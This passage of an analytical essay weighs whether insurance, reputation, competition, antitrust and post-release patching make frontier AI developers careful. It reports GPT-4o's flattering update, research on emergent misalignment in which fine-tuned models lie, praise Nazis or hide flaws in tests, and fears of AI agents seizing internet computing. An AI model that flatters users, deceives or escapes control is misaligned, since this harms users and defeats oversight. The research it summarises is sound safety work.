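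Trout adds, in favour of crude pricing, that premiums will rise as a company does more of a risky activity, even if the insurer knows only the company's size and how widely customers use its products. This could restrain an AI developer's growth without making any particular model safer.

### Insurance for AI

Insurers are trying to avoid many AI risks. Since January 2026, they have been able to add standard clauses excluding claims involving generative AI to general business policies, and at least six large insurers have filed their own exclusions, according to *AI Insurance Problem*, an anonymous post on an investors' forum.

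CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a new risk. Generative AI failed three outright and was under strain on five more. The most fundamental problem was that insurers couldn't see which models their customers used, how they used them, or whether the safeguards they claimed to have existed.

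Other companies (Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer) compete to price AI risks or provide dedicated cover. They mostly serve businesses that want reassurance before buying an AI product. But Trout reports that the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough insurance, even for lawsuits over harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated. Many policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and they expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which became a $16.5 billion business in the United States alone. They may well be right about the growth, but cyber insurance also shows that a line of insurance can grow large without making its customers much safer.

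Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to explain why insurers reduce harm in some industries but not others. He starts with how careful companies would be without insurance. If customers and courts already make them careful, insurers can add little, and moral hazard may make the companies less careful. Insurers can help more when companies are judgment-proof, overconfident or under pressure to race their rivals, especially if accidents hurt strangers who can't punish the company by buying elsewhere. He finds all of these conditions in frontier AI.

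Whether insurers make companies safer depends on the customers, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. An insurer competing for thousands of small customers has little reason to pay for a detailed inspection of each one, or for expensive safety research that its competitors can also use. Trout therefore thinks a broad requirement to insure routine AI risks would achieve little.

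He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. He would forbid developers to rely on "pure captives", insurance companies that they own individually, because a subsidiary is unlikely to discipline its parent. He also favours making developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, so that insurers would concentrate on preventing accidents instead of preparing legal defences.

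Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, but Trout argues that they have managed with very little data before. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. This proved roughly right, while a government report had suggested once in 20,000 years. Insurers can also test an AI model cheaply, which they can't do with a reactor. But reactor designs change slowly, whereas an AI insurer might have to redo its risk estimates for each new model.

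A mutual insurer could draw only on the money of its members and investors, so it couldn't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe either. But it could employ inspectors who understood frontier models and had the right to examine them before release. If developers couldn't operate without its cover, it could also stop releases it considered too dangerous. Makers of general-purpose software have never had to satisfy anyone with that power.

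## Reputation and competition

A software company that sells unreliable programs can lose customers to a more careful rival, even if nobody sues it and no insurer inspects it. Sacks was relying on this pressure, as well as on liability, when he told AI companies that the market already disciplines them.

### How reputation makes a company careful

A failure damages a company's reputation if people notice it, trace it to the company and then buy less from it.

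Suppose a software company can save $200 million by skipping a test. If it does, there is a 10 percent chance of a serious failure that the test would have prevented. Customers who blamed the company would cost it $5 billion in future profit. Its expected loss from skipping the test is:

chance of a failure × chance that customers trace it to the company × profit at risk

If customers trace half of such failures to the company, the expected loss is $250 million (0.10 × 0.5 × $5 billion), and the test is worth doing. If they trace only a tenth, the expected loss is $50 million, and the company skips the test. The test breaks even if they trace 40 percent.

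Customers must also be able to leave. If they trace half of the failures, but so many depend on the product that only $3 billion of profit is at risk, the expected loss is $150 million and the company again skips the test.

The calculation includes the company's lost profit but not the harm to anyone else. Liability aside, if the failure also costs strangers $50 billion, that loss doesn't affect the company unless its customers care enough about the strangers to leave. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect herself but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using her computer to attack Amazon. Anderson repeats this observation in *Why Information Security is Hard*, an influential 2001 paper on the economics of computer security.

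### What software companies lose when their products fail

Investors try to predict a company's profits, so researchers use share prices to estimate how much a failure costs the company. In an "event study", they compare how the share price moved after bad news with how it would probably have moved without the news.

In 2007 Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal published an event study of 147 announcements of security flaws in the products of 18 software companies. A company's shares fell about 0.6 percent on average when someone announced a flaw. That is less than many shares move on an ordinary day, but it came to about $860 million per announcement because some of the companies were very large. Shares fell further if the flaw was severe, if no patch was ready, or if the company was small or in a competitive market.

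These results support the defenders of software's record, since $860 million would pay for a lot of testing. But the loss came when the flaw became public, so a company also has a reason to keep quiet about flaws that nobody else has found.

Most later studies look at data breaches and measure something slightly different, the fall in the hacked company's share price. That company may be a hospital chain that bought the faulty software, so the software's maker may lose nothing.

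Even the companies that suffer breaches often lose little. In 2019, Vernon Richardson and colleagues studied 827 breaches at 417 companies and found that share prices fell by less than 0.3 percent on average. *The Impact of Data Breach on Short-Term Profit Margins* (Dalmadge, 2025) examined 441 breaches at 166 companies and found no harm to profit margins overall. Retailers' margins fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

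Other studies find larger losses. Since 2023, American public companies have had to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about any cyberattack that would matter to investors. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 of these reports and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent between the day before the report and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49 percent, while larger ones gained 0.43 percent. Block did not subtract the market's overall movement, so the exact figures are uncertain. But Telang and Wattal also found that small companies lose more.

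The losses may also last. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Companies that suffered a significant incident (one affecting at least 10,000 people) did worse than the index average over the period, but they may have differed from the average company in other ways. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* finds that the market reacts only briefly to a company's first hack, but it also finds changes in the company's policies for up to five years afterwards. Managers may therefore take a breach more seriously than investors do.

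Researchers still disagree about whether breaches have a reliable average effect on share prices. Software makers' shares do sometimes fall sharply. CrowdStrike's lost more than a third of their value after its 2024 outage, although they recovered within months. The evidence suggests that reputational damage hurts small companies much more than large ones, which is a reason to doubt that it will restrain frontier developers.

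### Why software sellers shipped early

Anderson explains why a software company might neglect security even if it has competitors and a reputation to protect. Many people want the program that others already use, because they can exchange files with those users and because other companies write add-ons for it. The first copy is expensive to produce and later copies cost almost nothing, so a seller with many customers has a large advantage. Customers also find it hard to switch once they have learned a program and stored their work in it.

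In such a market, one company tends to win most of the customers, and a company that spends another year on security may arrive too late. Anderson therefore calls it "perfectly rational" to ship a product early and get it right by version 3, a habit that people often blamed on Microsoft's culture. Early versions of Windows had weak security partly because strict security would have made work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attracted customers.

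Competition can fail even without these advantages for the winner, because buyers can't see how secure a product is. Anderson illustrates this with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will offer no more than the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that makes an unusually secure program may be unable to charge enough to cover the cost of making it secure.

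Parts of this account fit AI poorly. A chatbot is useful even if none of your friends use it, and a business can often replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding its software. Easier switching should make reputation more powerful. According to Trout, economists find that companies selling close substitutes may even spend too much on safety to win each other's customers. But he also reports that reputation generally becomes less effective as competition increases, because competition can leave each company with less profit to protect.

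### Whether AI customers can judge safety

Trout thinks customers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well. Benchmarks compare how often models invent facts, and reviewers write at length about mistakes in the code that models produce. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win many customers, so competition encourages developers to try. The comparison with software works well for faults of this kind.

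Customers find other risks harder to see. Few know how a developer uses their data, and a person may think a chatbot is working perfectly while it reinforces their delusions. A business that gives an AI system access to many of its operations may not be able to foresee what will go wrong.

Some businesses do ask for protection. Microsoft and other sellers have promised to cover certain copyright claims against their customers, and several insurers now sell policies to companies that want reassurance about an AI product. These arrangements mostly protect the buyer from small or medium losses. A bank can test how often a model misreports customers' balances, but it can't easily tell which developer is more likely to lose control of an AI agent in its own laboratory. Even if it could, it would have little commercial reason to pay extra for the safer developer's model.

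Carmakers' experience shows that safety sometimes helps sell cars. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, let its competitors use the design, and built a famous brand around safety. Unlike a seat belt, which protects the person who buys the car, a safeguard against AI-assisted terrorism mainly protects people who have never paid the developer.

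Arbel proposes that governments make safety more profitable. They could, for instance, give customers a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for using AI systems that pass a safety certification, or favour safer developers when government agencies buy AI. This could give buyers a reason to care about harms to strangers. Someone would still have to measure safety, and Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is.

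### How customers and investors have responded to AI incidents

There is little evidence that customers punished AI companies for the incidents of 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, and about 800 million in October. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Six days later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

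Investors were forgiving too. In September, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that less severe incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened at other AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

Any penalty from the incidents was too small to stop the companies' growth, though they might have grown even faster without the incidents.

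The clearest reaction to the Hugging Face attack came from inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its training. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for slower development. People who understand the technology may therefore put more pressure on a developer than its customers do.

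### How one company's accident can hurt its rivals

Customers often know an industry's reputation better than any single company's. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and the government became more hostile to the whole American nuclear industry. Trout expects a serious AI accident to have a similar effect on AI developers.

This should give developers a reason to watch each other, but it also weakens each one's reason to be careful. In the earlier example, suppose customers blame all five equal-sized companies for the failure instead of only the careless one. If the industry loses $5 billion in profit, each company loses $1 billion. The careless company's expected loss is then only $100 million, so it skips the $200 million test. Its four rivals bear the other $400 million of expected loss without saving any money from the skipped test.

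American nuclear operators realised after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued its manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other operators pressed the two companies to settle. The operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their performance. Trout credits it with raising safety standards throughout the industry. But the operators founded it only after the accident, and frontier AI developers have nothing comparable yet.

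### The race between developers

A careful developer also has to worry about what its rivals will do while it tests. Suppose two developers have new models that are nearly ready, and each can either test for another six months or release now. The figures below are invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | Company B tests | Company B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
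| **Company A releases now** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B tests, A earns 14 by releasing now and 10 by testing. If B releases now, A earns 6 by doing the same and 4 by testing. A should therefore release now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

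Reputation can solve the dilemma if it is strong enough. If releasing early cost a company more than $4 billion in expected lost business, both companies would test. A cost of $3 billion would deter a company only if its rival was also releasing early, so one company might test while the other released early. A cost of $1 billion would change nothing. In the earlier example, where customers traced half of the failures, the expected loss was $250 million.

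The problem is sometimes easier than the table makes it look, because real companies release many models, and each may hold back if it expects its rivals to do the same next time. But companies can't easily see how thoroughly their rivals test. A company may also think that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful AI will keep its lead permanently, and so see less reason to hold back now in exchange for its rivals' restraint later.

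Trout gives some evidence that the race has made AI companies less careful. Journalists have reported that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing the models. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time to a team working on how to control future superhuman AI. According to Arbel, the team received only 1 to 2 percent, and OpenAI later disbanded it. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. These examples suggest that competition isn't making the companies as careful as many experts would like, though they don't show how careful the companies would have been without it.

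### Amodei's proposals to slow the race

Amodei has run Anthropic on the theory that competition can also make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for a slower pace because he had come to think competition wasn't making AI safer fast enough. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to control AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

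He wanted developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that work on safety could keep up. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with their governments' support.
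3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators would let each company see whether the other was really testing, and the agreement would let them choose the top left box of the table together.

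Amodei explained his hopes for competition more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

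Reputation among potential recruits may be more promising than reputation among customers. Skilled researchers are scarce, and they can judge a laboratory's safety work much better than the average chatbot user. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to build powerful AI in order to lead the race to make it safe. Copying the safest company won't solve the problem if that company isn't safe enough.

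Amodei doesn't rely on competition alone. His second essay proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and would control the pace of progress more generally. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says these rules should add to liability, not replace it.

### What antitrust law forbids

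The second step of Amodei's plan could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss certain safety issues.

Sacks thought the AI companies didn't need an antitrust exemption. Constantin reports that he wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel".

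His advice is legally sound if he meant that each company should decide for itself, but then a company that slows down may lose its lead, as in the table. If he meant that the companies should agree to act together, he was recommending something that could break the law.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to produce less. If a court put an AI pause in this category, the companies' safety reasons wouldn't matter.

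A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it weighed benefits and harms. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise.

Felstead's analysis implies that the legal risk depends on how developers slow down:

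| How developers slow down | Antitrust risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses by its own decision | Low | Its rivals may overtake it |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test can halt another's work | Could slow the race if all the leading developers take part |
| Developers sign an agreement with each other to pause | High | Could slow the race if they can check that everyone complies |
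| A law requires developers to pause | Low | Slows every developer that the law can reach |

The features that make an agreement effective, such as inspections and penalties for breaking it, also help a plaintiff prove that it exists. But courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition between them. Developers could therefore campaign for a compulsory pause with much less legal risk than they would face by agreeing among themselves to pause.

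On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had said some coordination would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

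The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't deny that the safety concerns are genuine. They will have to prove that the companies agreed to hold back their products, since competitors may lawfully announce similar plans or publish safety research. But the lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because defending such a case can take years and companies that lose one must pay three times the damages.

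Critics have good reasons to be suspicious of a waiver. The leading developers could use a slowdown to protect their position or raise prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He would rather the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain which kinds of safety cooperation are acceptable. He thinks the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, because developers who obey a law aren't conspiring by doing so.

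### Whether developers can police themselves

An antitrust waiver would let developers cooperate but wouldn't make them keep their promises. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public.

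Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's investors pay evaluators as much as engineers, the evaluators will have a different reason not to offend the industry. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Sacks has also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei gave as an example.

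Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Even the first essay called on governments to require other frontier developers to accept evaluators, and the second proposed legislation. But until such a law exists, a developer can stop working with evaluators it finds inconvenient.

The nuclear industry's experience supports Karpf. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations relies mostly on peer pressure, but the federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence if peer pressure fails. Trout recounts that the institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to that regulator. American frontier AI developers do not need a licence to operate, so an evaluator inside one has no regulator with similar power to turn to.

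## Releasing first and fixing faults later

Liability, reputation and competition are supposed to make a company careful before it releases a product. Fixing faults after release limits the damage when it wasn't careful enough. Such repair may be the strongest part of the software industry's record, because programmers have never learned to write large programs without faults but have become very good at correcting them.

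### How a software fault gets repaired

A security flaw usually goes through six steps:

1. A user, an outside researcher or one of the maker's engineers finds the fault.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker, so that criminals don't hear about it first.
3. The maker's engineers reproduce it, which means making the program fail in the same way on their own machines.
4. They write a patch and check that the rest of the program still works.
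5. The company ships the patch and usually describes the fault in public.
6. Users install the patch.

People who find a software flaw often give the maker a deadline to fix it before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker might put off the fix.

Patch installation often goes wrong. *The Attack of the Clones* examined how 8.4 million Windows computers received patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in 10 popular programs. Some computers had several copies of the same faulty code, so a user could patch one copy and believe she had fixed the problem while another copy remained vulnerable.

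Releasing software first and fixing faults later keeps harm small under four conditions. Engineers must be able to locate the fault. The fix must not change anything else that matters. The maker must be able to deliver the fix to every copy. And the harm must be slow or small enough to tolerate until the fix arrives.

Ordinary software doesn't always meet these conditions. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty July 2024 update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so Delta's staff had to reset servers by hand.

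### Why companies sell early and patch later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company's choice between fixing bugs before release and fixing them afterwards. Once engineers have written a patch, sending it to another customer costs almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to write costs $100 per customer if there are 10,000 customers, and $1 per customer if there are a million. A company therefore gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it when it has more customers.

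In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases it earlier than a monopolist would. That product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the company invests more in patching it.

Defenders of the comparison can argue that with AI, as with other software, people go without something useful while a developer tests it. This argument is weaker when a fault does lasting damage before the developer patches it, or when it harms people who don't use the product and so gain nothing from its early release.

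Most frontier developers run their models on their own computers, an advantage that software companies mostly lacked in 2003. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor running software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. A vendor that runs the software itself can also change it for everyone at once.

### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

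OpenAI used this advantage in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and didn't require users to install anything. The episode lasted about five days.

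OpenAI removed the fault by restoring the old version, which worked whether or not the company had correctly diagnosed the cause. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. But a rollback only helps if some earlier version lacks the fault. It can't stop a model from inventing facts, because earlier models invented facts too.

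About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasts five days can reach many of them. The rollback did not reverse any decision a user had already made because of the chatbot's encouragement, such as resigning from a job.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Customer feedback helps software companies find faults, but here it had probably contributed to the model's flattery.

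### When training changes more than intended

If a developer has no good earlier version to go back to, it may have to train the model further, which can change the model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training.

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training had contained only code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

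How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that Betley's team trained for comparison. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, didn't become broadly misaligned on the original tests either. The team's explanation was that giving insecure code to someone who hasn't asked for it suggests bad intentions, and the model learns those intentions along with the code.

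Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

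They also found a repair that needed only about 120 examples of secure code and cut the misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours didn't fully return to their starting level.

Dubiński and colleagues give more reason to worry about repairing a model with further training. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, and it then almost always passed the standard tests. When the context resembled its earlier training on code, it misbehaved about ten times as often, though still in only 0.4 percent of answers.

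The gap was far wider when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard tests, but 22 percent of the time in contexts that resembled the code training. An engineer can check a bug fix by rerunning the test that exposed the bug, but a trained model may pass that test and still have the fault in contexts the test doesn't cover.

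Emergent misalignment doesn't occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. But the large models matter most here, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models it tested, including GPT-4.1.

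Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can avoid emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early prevented it while the model kept at least 90 percent of what it had learned about the task. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, mostly found that misalignment grew as models learned their narrow task better. Changing the training schedule for a model that was learning to give risky financial advice didn't help.

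The two results may be compatible, because harmful advice is closer to general bad behaviour than insecure code is. Schreiber and Goldstein found the problem harder to separate from the task when they trained models on medical material.

All these experiments used deliberately bad examples, which a developer repairing a fault would try to avoid, so they don't show that ordinary fixes usually go wrong. Still, they show that a developer can't assume a fix will change only the behaviour it targets, and so has to retest behaviour that seems unrelated. Programmers retest too, but they can read the code to see which other parts depend on the part they changed.

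### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer roll anything back. The Paris company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026.

Mistral launched a public preview of Large 4 before publishing the weights, and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It posted the weights on Hugging Face at the end of the month. One version runs on four Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so a fairly small organisation could run it.

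During the preview, Mistral could have corrected a fault for everyone. Now it can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old file will keep working for anyone who has it.

Makers of open-source software also depend on users to install patches, and their patches still do a lot of good because a flaw in, say, a free web server endangers the person running it, who therefore wants the patch. But if the fault in an AI model is that it helps people attack hospitals, the attackers would have to install the correction, and they have no reason to.

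Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. That rate applies to the model as released. Someone with the weights can train it further, which can weaken its refusals.

Customers have good reasons to want a model that its maker can't withdraw. Mistral tells security teams that they can test their own defences without depending on a provider's changing moderation policy. A hospital can keep the exact version it has checked, without the risk of being sent a bad update like the ones CrowdStrike sent to its customers and OpenAI sent to ChatGPT's users.

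The risk added by one release may also be small. Mistral's announcement reports a test of how well models find, reproduce and patch security flaws. Two other open models, one of them from DeepSeek, scored higher than Large 4, so recalling Large 4 alone would have taken little away from an attacker. But developers can use the same reasoning for each new release, and they can't undo any of those releases if it turns out to be wrong.

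### Bug bounties for AI

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maker agree on when to make the flaw public. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, can warn them all.

AI developers have copied these arrangements, with mixed results. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like an earlier paper on flaws in general-purpose AI (Longpre and others, 2025), it defines a flaw broadly, as any condition that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if no one has been harmed yet.

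Many AI researchers didn't know the reporting channels existed. The forms asked for 7 to 53 pieces of information, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The companies' bug bounties mostly cover security vulnerabilities. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. It isn't obvious where someone should have reported that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

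Reproducing an AI flaw is also harder. The same question can produce different answers, and the behaviour may depend on the model's version, its settings, the app and even the country in which the person used it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

The biggest difference concerns flaws that many models share. A way around one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models, but companies that receive a report don't pass it on by default, so the finder has to contact each company separately. Testers may also run into evidence that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse, and only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on how to handle it.

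The researchers tried to solve this with FLARE-AI, a single form that can send a standard report to several developers and coordinators. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where a company could subscribe to reports about particular models, along with legal protection for people who test in good faith. These are sensible ideas, and the software industry's experience suggests that they would bring in more reports. They would help people find and report flaws faster, but developers would still have to work out how to fix them.

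### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Late in 2026, AI developers were the ones reporting flaws, in systems they hadn't made. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

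The companies followed the customs of software security by reporting the weaknesses privately, consulting the US government about what to disclose and when, and keeping their methods secret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

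Coordinated disclosure normally starts with the maker of the faulty product, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the cryptography, so there is no maker to notify, and patching one program won't remove them. Organisations have to replace the affected methods wherever they use them, preferably with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to swap one method for another as the real measure of readiness.

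Replacing the cryptography takes time even for the best-informed organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. New cryptography also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, and later learns to read.

A software company can publish a patch and an explanation together, so it needs to keep a flaw secret only briefly. Details of the cryptographic discoveries may have to stay secret for as long as the migration takes, and that secrecy has drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing". Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or explained how badly the discoveries weakened them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)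 reports that people online speculated that banks were days or weeks from being exposed, and that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Secrecy helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. The joint statement gives a similar reason, that American laboratories aren't the only ones, for migrating quickly and for not slowing legitimate research. Both companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They can do that because they control the models. If a model with this ability had open weights, anyone could use it to look for the same weaknesses.

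The companies' choice of the NSA as recipient also raises a problem. The agency protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can have an interest in leaving a weakness unrepaired. In this case it issued a warning urging people to act. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called the warning "quite rare".

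The episode reflects fairly well on the software industry's customs, since the companies warned defenders before any known attack. It also supports testing models before release. Without those tests, a customer might have found the weaknesses first and told nobody.

### What staged release can catch

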